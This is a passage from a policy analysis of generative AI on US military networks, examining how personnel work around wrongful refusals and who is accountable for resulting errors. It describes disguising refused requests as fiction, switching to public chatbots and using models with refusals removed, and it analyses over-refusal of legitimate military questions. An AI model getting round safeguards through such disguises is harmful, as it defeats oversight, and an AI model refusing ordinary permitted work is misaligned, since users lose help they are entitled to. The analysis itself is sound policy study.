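| Running a private or altered model | Everything, including the operator's log | Whoever inspects the machine, which may be nobody | None of the approved tool's tests. Tests of the original model are a poor guide to an altered copy |

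Rewording a refused request is the least obvious departure from the baseline because it changes only how people use the system. An inspector who compared every component with the baseline would find nothing wrong, and an accuracy test covers only the kind of use that the testers tried.

Suppose an assistant correctly answers 95 percent of the plainly worded artillery questions that testers give it. After release, one user in five disguises such questions as fiction, and the assistant gets only 80 percent of those right. Its overall accuracy on artillery questions falls to 92 percent (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80), and users who disguise their questions get wrong answers 20 percent of the time, four times the rate the testers measured. A reviewer who samples the log for artillery questions will still find 95 percent accuracy, because the disguised questions look like stories and the reviewer will miss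 them.

One objection is that testers should have covered disguised requests, because people will always word requests in unexpected ways. Developers do test their models against jailbreaks, but those tests usually measure whether a model reveals harmful information, not whether it answers a disguised legitimate question accurately. A model could do badly on these tests because it answers too readily, and also get the artillery distance wrong.

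Approval under the weapons directive already depends on how a system is used. Commanders must use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their testing and training, and the officials who approve fielding must verify that someone is monitoring for changes in use. NIST's guidance similarly applies change control to operational procedures. Under either document, routinely disguising requests would count as a change even though the software is the same.

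This reasoning depends on written procedures, but some early users of GenAI.mil reported having no clear guidelines. If the baseline never specified how to describe a task, a user who invents a story departs from an unstated expectation, and a reviewer has no written rule to compare the conversation with.

When a user switches to a public chatbot, the approved assistant's baseline does not change, so an audit of GenAI.mil would find nothing wrong. Auditors would have to check other machines to detect the switch. The new software instruction requires commercial software inventories that connect to monitoring tools, so that staff can find and remove unauthorised programs. These inventories should help on the department's own networks but not with personal phones.

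An altered model can be harder to recognise because it may keep the original's name and size. Under the software instruction, reviewers are to consider whether third-party software has integrity protections such as cryptographic signatures, which show whether a file differs from the one its publisher released. A signature check would detect changes to an official model's file, but not performance losses like those FitzGerald and colleagues measured.

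The same instruction requires reviewers of open-source software to distinguish projects run by established foundations from those controlled by individuals or small, unaudited groups. Many models with their refusals removed would probably fare badly in such a review. A military authority could still approve one after testing it. The altered model would then have its own baseline and would no longer be a workaround.

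### How hidden workarounds distort usage data

Change control works only if somebody proposes a change, and maintainers need evidence of a problem before they can propose one. The software instruction directs developers to collect usage data and satisfaction ratings, and the services and agencies must use such data in regular product reviews. Workarounds can make wrongful refusals look rare or harmless in that data, though no known study has measured this in a military system.

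Suppose users need help with 10,000 tasks a month, and the assistant wrongly refuses 120 of them. In the first month, 60 of the 120 users reword their requests and succeed on the third attempt, after two refusals each. The other 60 stop after one refusal. The log records 180 refusals, so a maintainer who assumes that each refusal is a separate task will overestimate the problem.

By the sixth month, users have learned to expect refusals. For the same 120 tasks, 60 people now open with a disguised request that works the first time, 30 go straight to another tool, and the remaining 30 are refused. The monthly count of refusals has fallen from 180 to 30. A maintainer might conclude that the assistant has improved, but nobody has changed it, and it would still refuse all 120 tasks if users described them plainly.

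More generally, let *r* be the share of tasks the assistant would wrongly refuse, *d* the share of those that users successfully disguise from the start, and *s* the share they take elsewhere without asking. If everyone else tries once, the refusal rate in the log is

*r* × (1 − *d* − *s*) / (1 − *r* × *s*).

For the sixth month, this gives 0.3 percent, but the true rate is 1.2 percent. The gap widens as users get better at avoiding refusals.

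This pattern is plausible given the civilian users who started with a jailbreak, but it is unknown whether military users learn the same habit. Some would complain instead, and a few detailed complaints could be stronger evidence than a reassuring chart.

Disguised requests may also distort the training of later models. If a soldier presented an artillery question to CamoGPT as part of a novel, the developers of EdgeRunner-Camo might have removed it from their training data as non-military. There is no public evidence on how often this happened.

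Maintainers who do notice a growing number of violent fictional requests might mistake them for misuse and tighten the filter. The officer's disguised question would then be refused too, and the official correction would have made the original fault worse.

### A steering mode on the USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of the tanker *Alnic MC* near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. The crew had been steering in backup manual mode. Written guidance made computer-assisted manual mode the norm, but The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* reports that crews commonly used backup manual mode on the *McCain* and other ships with the same equipment.

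In normal mode, two people had to act before steering control could pass from one station to another. The backup mode removed that safeguard and let one person take control alone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that someone at the station next to the helm probably did so by accident, according to findings reprinted by PassageMaker. The helmsman believed the ship had lost steering, and it began to turn left.

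The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S McCain Collision* states that the ship had no mechanical fault in its steering or propulsion. Several more transfers of control followed, and one swung the rudder hard left. The safety board found that the crew would probably have avoided the collision by pressing an emergency button that restored manual control.

This closely resembles rewording a refused request. The crew used the approved equipment, and an inspection of its parts would have found nothing wrong, but their habit had removed a protection that the written procedure assumed. The habit seemed safe, presumably because on most days nobody transferred control by mistake.

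The comparison is flawed. Backup manual mode was a designed feature that crews used openly, whereas a false story hides what the user is doing. The sailors were also not working around a refusal. The mode was only a contributing factor in the accident. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. According to an investigation quoted in Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*, several sailors on watch had come from a ship with significantly different steering controls. Better training might have prevented the accident even in backup mode. The steering errors also took effect within minutes, while other people can usually check an exercise plan before anyone acts on it.

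### Practical drift and the Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. *Friendly Fire* (Snook, 2000) explains the accident partly through "practical drift", in which everyday practice gradually moves away from written procedure. The rules for the no-fly zone required fighters to sweep the area before other aircraft entered, but Army helicopters routinely went in earlier. The helicopters were also transmitting the identification code for flights outside the zone, so one of the electronic checks the fighters ran failed to recognise them.

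Snook argues that each unit had sensibly adapted the rules to its own work but assumed that other units still followed them as written. The differences caused little trouble until the units suddenly depended on one another. A similar mismatch could develop around an AI assistant if users learn to disguise requests while maintainers assume that the log describes real tasks and colleagues assume that a figure from an approved tool came from an ordinary question.

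However, the mismatch in Iraq had almost three years to develop, while GenAI.mil has been open for one. Radar operators could also sometimes see the helicopters, whereas people near a user may never see the prompt. Snook reconstructed a single disaster, which supports the mechanism by showing how drift contributed to an accident. His account can't be used to estimate the risk because it doesn't show how often units drift from procedure without harm.

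### Barcode checks in hospitals

The hospital case matches the second-order effect best. Koppel and colleagues (2008) studied software that requires nurses to check that a medicine is meant for the patient by scanning the barcodes on the medicine and the patient's wristband. For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, they observed nurses at two hospitals, interviewed staff at five and analysed records of overridden warnings. They identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 kinds of cause. The causes were often mundane, such as smudged barcodes, missing wristbands, failing batteries and unreliable wireless connections.

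Nurses overrode warnings for 4.2 percent of patients and 10.3 percent of medicines in the records. Other workarounds never produced a warning. Some staff attached copies of patients' barcodes to carts, doorjambs or their own belt rings and scanned those instead of the patients' wristbands, and the computer would record a successful check. An administrator who looked only at overrides would miss this practice, much as a maintainer who counts only refusals would miss a disguised artillery question.

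The causes also suggest where to look for a remedy. Koppel and colleagues concluded that shortcomings in the system's design and its fit with nurses' work encouraged workarounds. A nurse who cannot scan a soaked wristband still has to give the medicine, and an assistant that refuses ordinary military questions puts its users in a comparable position.

A barcode check, though, has a definite right answer, because the medicine either is or isn't the one prescribed for that patient. Whether an assistant should answer a question about weapons can depend on who is asking and why, so some of its refusals will be correct, unlike a scan that fails because the label is smudged. A nurse can also read the label and ask for the patient's name, while an officer who disguises a question may have no quick way to check the distance the assistant gives. Finally, the study identified possible consequences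 of the workarounds, such as wrong doses, but did not measure how many patients they harmed.

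## Who is accountable for work produced through a workaround?

A Marine who copies a wrong safety distance from GenAI.mil into a plan is accountable for the error, however the assistant came to produce it. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), a service-wide message of 21 January (MARADMIN 018/26), states that "the user is accountable for any products derived from the system." It also made GenAI.mil the service's main platform for generative AI and required all personnel to check the platform's output before using it officially.

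Under this rule, a user can't excuse a wrong figure by blaming the assistant, because the message warns that such tools may produce inaccurate, biased or incomplete information. The rule covers civilian employees and contractors as well as Marines. It makes no exception for refusals, so an officer who gets the distance on the third attempt has the same duty to check it as one who gets it on the first.

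### What the rule leaves open

The sentence on accountability covers only products derived from GenAI.mil. The message still permits other approved systems, such as CamoGPT, for their intended purposes, and it does not mention public chatbots or private models. A Marine could hardly argue that he or she is less accountable for work done with an unapproved tool than with an approved one, but that conclusion has to come from general military law rather than from the message.

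The message does not define "user" either, which matters when several people handle a document. Suppose a sergeant questions the assistant, a captain pastes the answer into the plan, and a major signs it. Only the sergeant used GenAI.mil. The captain and the major relied on the answer without knowing whether the sergeant got it with a plain question or an invented story.

The message gives commanders one specific duty, which is to get approval from the Deputy Commandant for Information before their command develops, buys or fields its own generative AI. It does not cover a commander who sets a deadline too short for anyone to check the AI's answers, or who knows that staff disguise refused requests and lets them continue.

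The accountability of the officials who approve and run the tool is also unclear. The deputy commandant governs all generative AI in the Marine Corps, but the Defense Department runs GenAI.mil. Whoever granted the platform's authority to operate accepted the risks of the system as tested, which may not have included the risk of too many refusals. If a filter wrongly blocked artillery questions for six months, no one would be accountable for it under the message. Users can report problems to a help desk, but the message sets no deadline for a reply.

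The vendor does not appear in the message. Its obligations depend mainly on its contracts with the department, and only parts of those are public.

### Orders, commanders and records

Military law fills some of these gaps. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for US service members, makes it an offence to violate a lawful general order or regulation, to disobey another lawful order that the person knew about, or to neglect one's duties. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the accused knew of a general order, but they must show that it imposed a rule on individuals, because a service member can't disobey mere guidance.

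*Large Language Models*, DeLaCerda's article for Air Force lawyers, explains that personnel may handle controlled unclassified information only on the department's own systems or on approved contractor systems. Someone who pastes it into a public chatbot violates that rule even if the chatbot's answer is correct.

Other limits are weaker. In 2023 the Navy recommended against using commercial language models for any operational purpose, even when no controlled information was involved. DeLaCerda treats this as a restriction that personnel must respect, but a prosecutor would struggle to base a charge on a recommendation. No known published rule specifically forbids presenting a real task to an approved assistant as fiction, so a charge would probably have to rest on neglect of duty, such as failing to check the distance. Civilian employees would normally face workplace discipline instead,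 and contractors would face remedies under their contracts.

Command responsibility has a broad meaning and a narrow one. In everyday military use, commanders answer for everything their units do or fail to do, and can lose their posts without having committed a crime. Under the law of war, commanders can be criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. An honest mistake about a safety distance is not ordinarily a war crime, so the narrow meaning would rarely apply to the artillery case. The broad meaning would apply even if the commander had never heard of the workaround.

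Federal law also requires agencies to keep records of their business. The department's definition of a record, reproduced in the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), covers recorded information in any form, including training material, that is worth preserving as evidence of decisions or operations. The exchange that produced a safety distance for an exercise could be a record, but a request to tidy up an email probably would not be.

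Under 44 U.S.C. § 2911, employees who create a record on an unofficial messaging account must copy it to an official account when they send it or forward a complete copy within 20 days. But the statute defines electronic messages in terms of communication between individuals, so it may not cover a conversation with a chatbot. The general duty to preserve records would still apply, but without the 20-day deadline.

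### One flawed annex, four routes

Suppose the officer's artillery section becomes a targeting annex, the part of a plan that matches targets with weapons, and the safety distance in it is 200 metres too short. A safety officer notices the error before anyone fires, and an investigator begins work three months later. The wrong figure could have reached the annex in four ways.

In the simplest case, the officer asked GenAI.mil a plain question and it answered. The platform offers persistent chat histories, so the request and the answer should still be in the officer's account unless someone has deleted them. The investigator would also want the audit log, because the chat history is designed to help users organise their conversations and may not keep everything. No public document establishes how long GenAI.mil keeps either record, or whether either one identifies the exact model version.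 If neither does, the investigator could try to match the time of the exchange with a record of changes to the platform. Even if the officer didn't state a purpose, the question would make it fairly obvious.

The officer might instead have reworded a refused question. An honest rewording would leave a better record than the plain question, because it would probably include the purpose. If the officer presented the question as part of a novel, the recorded purpose would be false. The investigator could still recover the request and the answer, though a search for artillery questions might miss them. The exchange would also be evidence that the officer had concealed the real task.

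If the officer turned to a public chatbot after a refusal, the approved assistant's log would contain at most that refusal. The later conversation, including any purpose the officer gave, might survive in the officer's personal account or on the chatbot company's servers. To get it, the investigator would need the officer's cooperation or legal authority to demand it from the company. The company might also be the only party able to identify which model version was used.

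If the officer ran a private model on a laptop, all the evidence might be on that machine, and the conversation would survive only if the program had saved it.

| Route | Request | Model version | Answer | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question on GenAI.mil | Probably recoverable | Recoverable if the platform's records are complete | Probably recoverable | Recoverable if the officer gave one |
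| Question disguised as fiction on GenAI.mil | Probably recoverable, but harder to find | Recoverable if the platform's records are complete | Probably recoverable | Recoverable but false |
| Public chatbot | Only from the officer or the company | Perhaps from the company | Only from the officer or the company | Only from the officer or the company |
| Private model | Only from the laptop, if the program saved it | Only if the model file survives | Only from the laptop or the annex | Only from the laptop, if the program saved it |

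These judgments are inferences from how the tools work, since nobody has published a test of this kind. The officer has the same responsibility for the annex in all four cases, but investigators are much less likely to establish what happened once the work leaves GenAI.mil. The department holds the evidence for the approved tool. For the other two routes, the person under investigation holds much of it and may lawfully decline to answer questions that could incriminate them.

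Record-keeping on GenAI.mil creates a bad incentive to use private models instead. An officer who makes an honest mistake on GenAI.mil leaves a full record of it, but one who uses a private model can claim to have misread the manual.

Complete logs also create a risk. Military prosecutors and defence lawyers can belong to the same service's legal corps, and DeLaCerda warns that they must not have access to each other's prompts. A log kept for investigators therefore needs strict limits on who can read it.

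### The Signal inquiries

The closest audited parallel is the use of messaging apps. On 2 December 2025, the Defense Department's inspector general published two reports on staff who conducted official business through apps the department did not control.

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) examined Secretary Hegseth's use of Signal, a commercial messaging app, on 15 March 2025, the day of US strikes against Houthi forces in Yemen. About two hours before the first planned strike, Hegseth sent launch and strike times from a personal phone to a group chat. The chat had 19 members, including a journalist whom an official had added by mistake.

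The investigators concluded that Hegseth had the authority to decide whether the information needed to be classified. But he broke the department's rules by using a personal device for official business and an unapproved app to send nonpublic information. He was in a secure facility at home, with several approved ways to communicate.

The investigators had difficulty getting evidence. They asked for the phone, but a senior official refused to provide it. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. The department supplied screenshots of the chat from 27 March, but a significant part of the conversation was missing because the app had automatically deleted some messages. The screenshots came 12 days after the strikes, within the 20-day limit for preserving records. Such a limit offers little protection when an app can delete messages before it expires.

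The department also had a fuller version that the White House Counsel's Office had compiled from public information and participants' phones. It declined to share this version, saying it had not created it. The investigators therefore relied partly on the transcript in The Atlantic, the journalist's magazine. They found that Hegseth and his office had failed to keep the records that federal law required. A department lawyer blamed a pressing work and travel schedule but supplied no supporting documents.

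The investigators could still use official records to trace where the information had come from. The Signal message closely matched a secret email that the head of US Central Command had sent the evening before, including one identical phrase. A later email gave different strike times, which supported the conclusion that the first email was the source. An investigator could similarly trace the annex by matching an unusual figure or phrase with an assistant's answer, but only if a copy of the answer survived.

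The other report, a review of seven inquiries published between 2021 and 2024, shows why staff turned to unapproved apps. Some believed the apps were secure. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some staff used unauthorised video apps and personal laptops because their organisations were not ready for mass remote work. Air Force personnel in Romania, helping move equipment to Ukraine, lacked both suitable communications equipment and clear guidance on what was classified. Commands that worked with foreign partners found that official tools did not meet all their needs, and the partners could not always use those tools.

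These reasons resemble a refusal in that the approved tool was missing or could not do the job. In other cases, people had less excuse. The director of the Defense Digital Service, a team of technology specialists, used an unauthorised app and condoned its use by subordinates. Four of the director's 11 subordinates told investigators there was a perception that people used the app to avoid public-records requests and record-keeping rules.

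The DoD Office of Inspector General made six new recommendations. It said the department should provide tools that met users' needs and preserved records, train senior leaders, cover the risks of outside apps in annual cyber training, and clarify who could approve exceptions. It also recommended assessing how widely staff used such apps and sending the results to the department's chief information officer.

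The department's information office accepted most of the recommendations at least in part but rejected the change to annual training as redundant. The intelligence and security office objected that its limited authority and privacy concerns prevented it from measuring how widely staff used the apps. It offered to add two questions to a survey planned for 2027, which the inspector general considered too late and too limited. Of 48 recommendations from the seven earlier inquiries, 22 were still open in September 2025.

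Even the rules on who could approve outside apps conflicted. The main instruction let the heads of the department's components approve them, while a 2023 memorandum reserved final approval for a senior official in the information office. An updated instruction in March 2025 did not resolve the conflict. A user could therefore have obtained permission in good faith from someone who lacked the authority to give it. Similar uncertainty about AI tools would make it harder to decide whether the user or the approving official was at fault.

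None of these cases involved an AI refusal. Other people in a group chat can keep copies of the messages, which is how The Atlantic came to have a transcript, but a chatbot conversation has no other human participant. If the user deletes it, the only remaining copy may be the vendor's.

### What vendors can see

Vendors differ greatly in how much military use they can see. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deal for classified networks in which the company's models run only in the cloud. OpenAI operates the safety software itself, including classifiers it can update. Its engineers with security clearances help the government, and its cleared safety researchers stay involved.

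OpenAI wrote that this arrangement lets it independently verify that nobody crosses its three limits on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. That requires some view of how people use the models. The published terms do not specify whether staff can read individual prompts, how long the company keeps them or whether a military investigator could obtain them. The agreement also covers classified networks, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI can see on GenAI.mil.

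A vendor that runs the safety software bears more responsibility. The agreement lets the department use the models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI keeps full discretion over its safeguards. An OpenAI classifier could therefore block the artillery question even if the question were lawful and allowed by the contract. The company would be directly responsible for that refusal, but the published terms include no procedure for correcting it.

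Anthropic had much less access. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told an appeals court it had no visibility into its models, no control over them and no "kill switch" for them once the Pentagon had deployed them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor recorded for them. Anthropic also did not perform or supervise the tests that the department and cloud providers ran before approving a model.

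If an officer had used Claude Gov for the targeting annex, Anthropic could have explained how it trained the model but could not have said what the officer asked. An investigator would have had to get the prompt from the department or the contractor that hosted the model. The risk score might also have helped by showing that the monitor had rated the request as dangerous.

The federal appeals court in Washington did not accept that this lack of access removed the vendor's influence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department can't use systems "trapped in amber". This reasoning suggests that responsibility for refusals would be split, with the vendor responsible for the behaviour it trained into a version and the department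 responsible for testing that version and deciding to keep it. This is an inference, since the court was applying a law on supply-chain risk and did not consider who is liable for a bad answer.

A vendor that approved individual exceptions to its limits would also share responsibility for what followed. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told the California court that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of its limits. The department regarded such a role for a vendor as an unacceptable operational risk. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

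### Does responsibility always stay with the human?

The case for holding the user responsible is that software can't face a court-martial or lose a command, and the user decides whether to rely on its answers. A clear rule also gives people a reason to check those answers. Without one, everyone involved in a bad plan could blame the assistant.

The principle that a human is always responsible does not identify which human. Other people chose the model, set the filter's threshold, approved the system and gave the officer an hour to finish. The Marine Corps rule makes the person closest to the answer responsible. That person is the easiest to find but often has the least power over the others' choices.

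The rule also depends on users having time to check. Suppose the annex contains 30 figures from the assistant. At four minutes to find each one in a manual, checking them all would take two hours, twice the time the officer has. The officer would have to miss the deadline, leave some figures unchecked or do without the assistant. A commander who set that deadline and expected staff to use AI would be partly to blame for an unchecked figure.

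In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, a human operator who had little control over it can absorb the blame, which protects the system's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators took much of the blame although a control room light had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

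A GenAI.mil user is in a similar position in some respects. The user did not choose or train the models, may not know why one refused, and cannot change a faulty filter. If the assistant answers a plain question with a confident but wrong distance, blaming only the user would hide the failures of the people who built and tested it.

The objection is weaker when the user has chosen a workaround. The officer who disguised the artillery question knew about the refusal and decided to conceal the task. The officer could have opened the manual, asked for more time or left the distance blank with a note. Colleagues who received the annex had none of these choices because they did not know there had been a problem. Elish's argument concerns people with limited control, and the officer controlled the concealment, though not the filter.

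Defenders of the Marine Corps rule can add that holding the officer accountable does not reduce the responsibility of the commander who tolerated the practice or the administrator who ignored complaints. That is correct in principle, but it helps only if someone investigates them too, and an inquiry that starts with the officer named in the chat history could easily stop there.

The inspector general's messaging cases show that an inquiry can look beyond the person who broke the rules. The personnel in Romania had broken the rules themselves, but all three recommendations were for their commander to review the guidance, supply the equipment and improve training. At the Defense Digital Service, where the director had set the example, the inspector general recommended that the Secretary of Defense take action over the director's conduct. In both cases, responsibility was assigned according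 to what each person could have changed.

Applied to the annex, that approach would hold the officer responsible for the false story and the unchecked figure, and the commander for the deadline. The administrator would be responsible for failing to correct a mistaken refusal after someone reported it, and the vendor for any filter it ran itself.

Spreading responsibility across many people risks leaving no one accountable. The inspector general made no recommendation about Hegseth's use of Signal because it was one instance of a department-wide problem. If hundreds of officers disguised their requests, each could argue that their conduct was also part of a wider problem, and an inquiry might recommend better training with no consequences for anyone.

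How far an inquiry goes will also depend on what each person can prove. An officer who reported the refusal in writing could show that the administrator knew about it, but officers who expect to be punished for reporting are unlikely to leave that evidence.

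## What would reduce workarounds, and at what cost?

Personnel use unapproved tools for several reasons, so ending wrongful refusals would end only some of that use. In the earlier example, 60 visits to a public chatbot followed refusals, but the refusals caused only 20 of them. The other 40 came from habit, convenience or a preference for another product.

| Remedy | Effect on wrongful refusals | Effect on other motives for switching | Main cost |
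|---|---|---|---|
| Models that refuse less | Prevents many of them | None | The model may also answer requests that the armed forces want it to refuse |
| Access matched to role and task | Prevents many of them for approved users | Little | Someone has to verify users, and an intruder with a valid login gains the same access |
| Logged override | Lets the user get past them | None | Overrides may become routine, and someone has to review them |
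| Protected reporting | Helps maintainers find and correct them | Some, if users also report missing features | Staff have to answer reports, and some rule-breaking goes unpunished |
| Blocking, monitoring and training | None, apart from teaching people to word requests clearly | Makes unapproved tools harder to use on official computers | Use may move to personal phones |

No known study has tested any of these remedies in an armed force. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where some record systems let staff override access controls.

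### Models that refuse less

Vendors can supply models that accept more military requests from the start. Anthropic did this in June 2025 with Claude Gov, a set of models for US agencies that work in classified environments. The company built them using feedback from agencies. It said they "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and had gone through the same safety testing as its other models.

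The argument for this change is that an analyst with clearance gains nothing when a model refuses to summarise a secret document, though a public assistant might reasonably treat the marking as a sign of a leak. Anthropic did not say how much less the models refuse, or whether the change extends to subjects such as weapons effects.

Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reports that two of the vendors on GenAI.mil, Google and xAI, went further, accepting the Pentagon's "all lawful use" terms and removing some model-level restrictions. OpenAI accepted the terms too but planned to offer the same ChatGPT it offers everyone else, with its standard guardrails. Albergotti does not identify the restrictions, and none of the companies responded to requests for comment. Other coverage described OpenAI's product as a custom version, and the one that opened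 in August may differ from the one OpenAI planned in February.

If the report is right, an artillery officer who got a refusal from ChatGPT could get an answer from Gemini or Grok on the same platform, without needing a workaround. The officer would learn to start with the most permissive model, even if another model gave more accurate distances.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The Defense Department sought an explicit commitment from OpenAI to provide models that rarely refuse. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a contract document, P00003, that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The document expanded a 2025 prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's deliverables included "Mission Models", which the document defined as models that are designed for national security and "have minimal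 refusal rates".

OpenAI denies agreeing to this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document was an earlier draft from the department, and that the department agreed to remove the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. A department spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

Some evidence points the other way. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was labeled a draft. A separate document signed by both parties shows that OpenAI agreed on 6 February 2026 to an expanded version with the same P00003 label. A government lawyer confirmed that the document The Intercept received was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that the document was not the final version.

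The department almost certainly asked for the clause, since OpenAI itself says so. There is no proof that OpenAI ever accepted it, because neither side has released the final text. A later version, signed on 27 February for classified networks, has the same heading, but the government redacted everything beneath it. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, though that does not affect what the government's documents contain.

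The phrase is a poor specification, whoever agreed to it, because it sets no number and does not distinguish lawful requests from harmful ones. Suppose a department tests two models on 990 legitimate requests and 10 that any armed force would want refused.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests refused, out of 990 | 11 | 15 |
| Harmful requests refused, out of 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Overall refusal rate | 2.0% | 1.5% |

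Model B has the lower refusal rate, although it does worse on both lawful and harmful requests. A better clause would set a maximum refusal rate for lawful requests and a minimum for harmful ones. It would also need an accuracy requirement, because altering a model to refuse less can make its other answers worse.

The department already has a way to supply the test questions. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* found that the 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI allowed the companies to receive test datasets for defence uses. Those datasets could include ordinary questions about shell fragments. The department would have to hold back some questions for the final check, because a company that has seen the whole test can train a model to pass it.

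### Who should set a model's limits?

The Pentagon holds that vendors should not set limits on lawful military use. In January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, Secretary Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused such a term on 26 February, the day before Hegseth's deadline. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, quote the department as saying it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use of a critical capability.

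This argument works well for the artillery question because the commander is accountable for the exercise and can judge whether the question is lawful. The vendor's engineers set the model's behaviour months earlier and knew nothing about the exercise.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company's two exceptions, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". That is a fair answer about contract terms, but a refusal interrupts a task even if nobody at the company meant to interfere. A mistaken refusal about shell fragments may therefore intrude on a commander's work more than a written exception that never comes up.

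Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards". The phrase could mean that, but a model could in principle answer lawful military questions and still refuse to help with crimes. In practice that combination is hard to achieve, at least by altering a finished model. The version of EdgeRunner 20B that answered most of the veterans' questions also refused far fewer of the harmful requests.

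Like the Pentagon, Khlaaf objects to private companies making decisions about warfare that are a state's responsibility, including decisions about the guardrails on its military. They disagree about what should replace the companies' judgment.

Mieke Eoyang, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, wrote the Defense One article in favour of keeping some guardrails. Eoyang imagines a disgruntled service member who asks an assistant how to evade security and sell classified data, and another who asks for help with ransomware from a military network. Suitable guardrails could "help trip alarms" in such cases. Eoyang proposes that the department and the companies decide together which queries a system should block, redirect or report to the user's command.

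A system can flag a prompt without refusing it. The monitor in Claude Gov scored prompts for risk without blocking any, so a reviewer could in principle examine a suspicious request while honest users got their answers. But someone trying to steal data would also get an answer before anyone read the alert. Refusing and raising an alert are both justified when someone tries to steal classified data, but neither is needed for a question about shell fragments in an exercise plan.

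The department could write the list of requests to refuse, have vendors train models to follow it, and test the result. This would answer the objection about the chain of command and keep the alarms, but it would do little to restrain the department. Anthropic's exceptions concerned what the government might choose to do, and the government could leave anything its leaders find inconvenient off its own list. Anyone who sees a vendor's limits as a check on the state will find this solution inadequate, even if it removes every wrongful refusal.

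### Access matched to role and task

Making a model refuse less gives every user the same added access, including users who don't need it. A narrower alternative is to match access to a user's verified role, as AI companies already do for computer security, where defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions.

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how it works. After an individual passes an automated identity check, the company's existing models interrupt their legitimate security work less often. Users who give further proof that they are defenders can request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less of this work. In April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

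Anthropic's version resembles what a military headquarters would need. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*, an administrator at a large customer assigns access by role, so the customer decides which of its staff qualify.

Governments have started to join these programmes. In April, a source told Axios (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026) that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reports that OpenAI then promised to extend the programme to governments at every level, including for national security missions. Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that by November the company had given NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI, and that NATO operators had built and deployed AI agents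 in an exercise with its help.

GenAI.mil could apply the same idea to weapons questions. The smart card already identifies the user. The department would have to add the user's current job, and the user would choose a task, such as artillery planning. The platform would then relax its filter for questions about shell fragments but keep it for questions about breaking into computers.

The benefit of giving some users wider access depends on what share of the hard requests they send. In a hypothetical headquarters with 1,000 users, 50 weapons specialists each send 40 hard requests a month, and the other 950 users send one each. Giving the specialists wider access would cover 2,000 of the 2,950 hard requests, or 68 percent, and leave the settings unchanged for 95 percent of users.

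The remaining 950 requests show a weakness. Military staff change jobs often and cover for one another, so a logistics officer may have to write the artillery section while a colleague is away. If updating the officer's role takes three days, the officer will still get refusals in the meantime. Wider categories would reduce this problem but would give more people access they seldom need.

Anthropic warns that even approved users may meet refusals and filter blocks for permitted work. Specialised models can also gain new restrictions. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, to be more cautious about a user's intent than its predecessor. Neither company has published refusal rates that would show how much approval helps.

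A more serious objection is that verifying a user's role does not prove that their purpose is honest. The disgruntled service member in Eoyang's example has a real card and a real job. Eoyang also points out that Chinese hackers have used stolen credentials to pass as legitimate users. An intruder with an officer's credentials would have the same access as that officer. OpenAI's *Enterprise trusted access for cyber* states that the company does not expect its identity checks to prevent all misuse.

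Companies compensate by monitoring how approved customers use the models. OpenAI may limit access to the most permissive ones where it keeps no copies of prompts or where customers use them through another company's platform. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an application form, currently excludes organisations with a no-retention arrangement. Military deployments can leave a vendor just as little to monitor, as Claude's did. If the department joined a commercial programme, it therefore could not rely on the vendor's monitoring and would have to monitor use itself.

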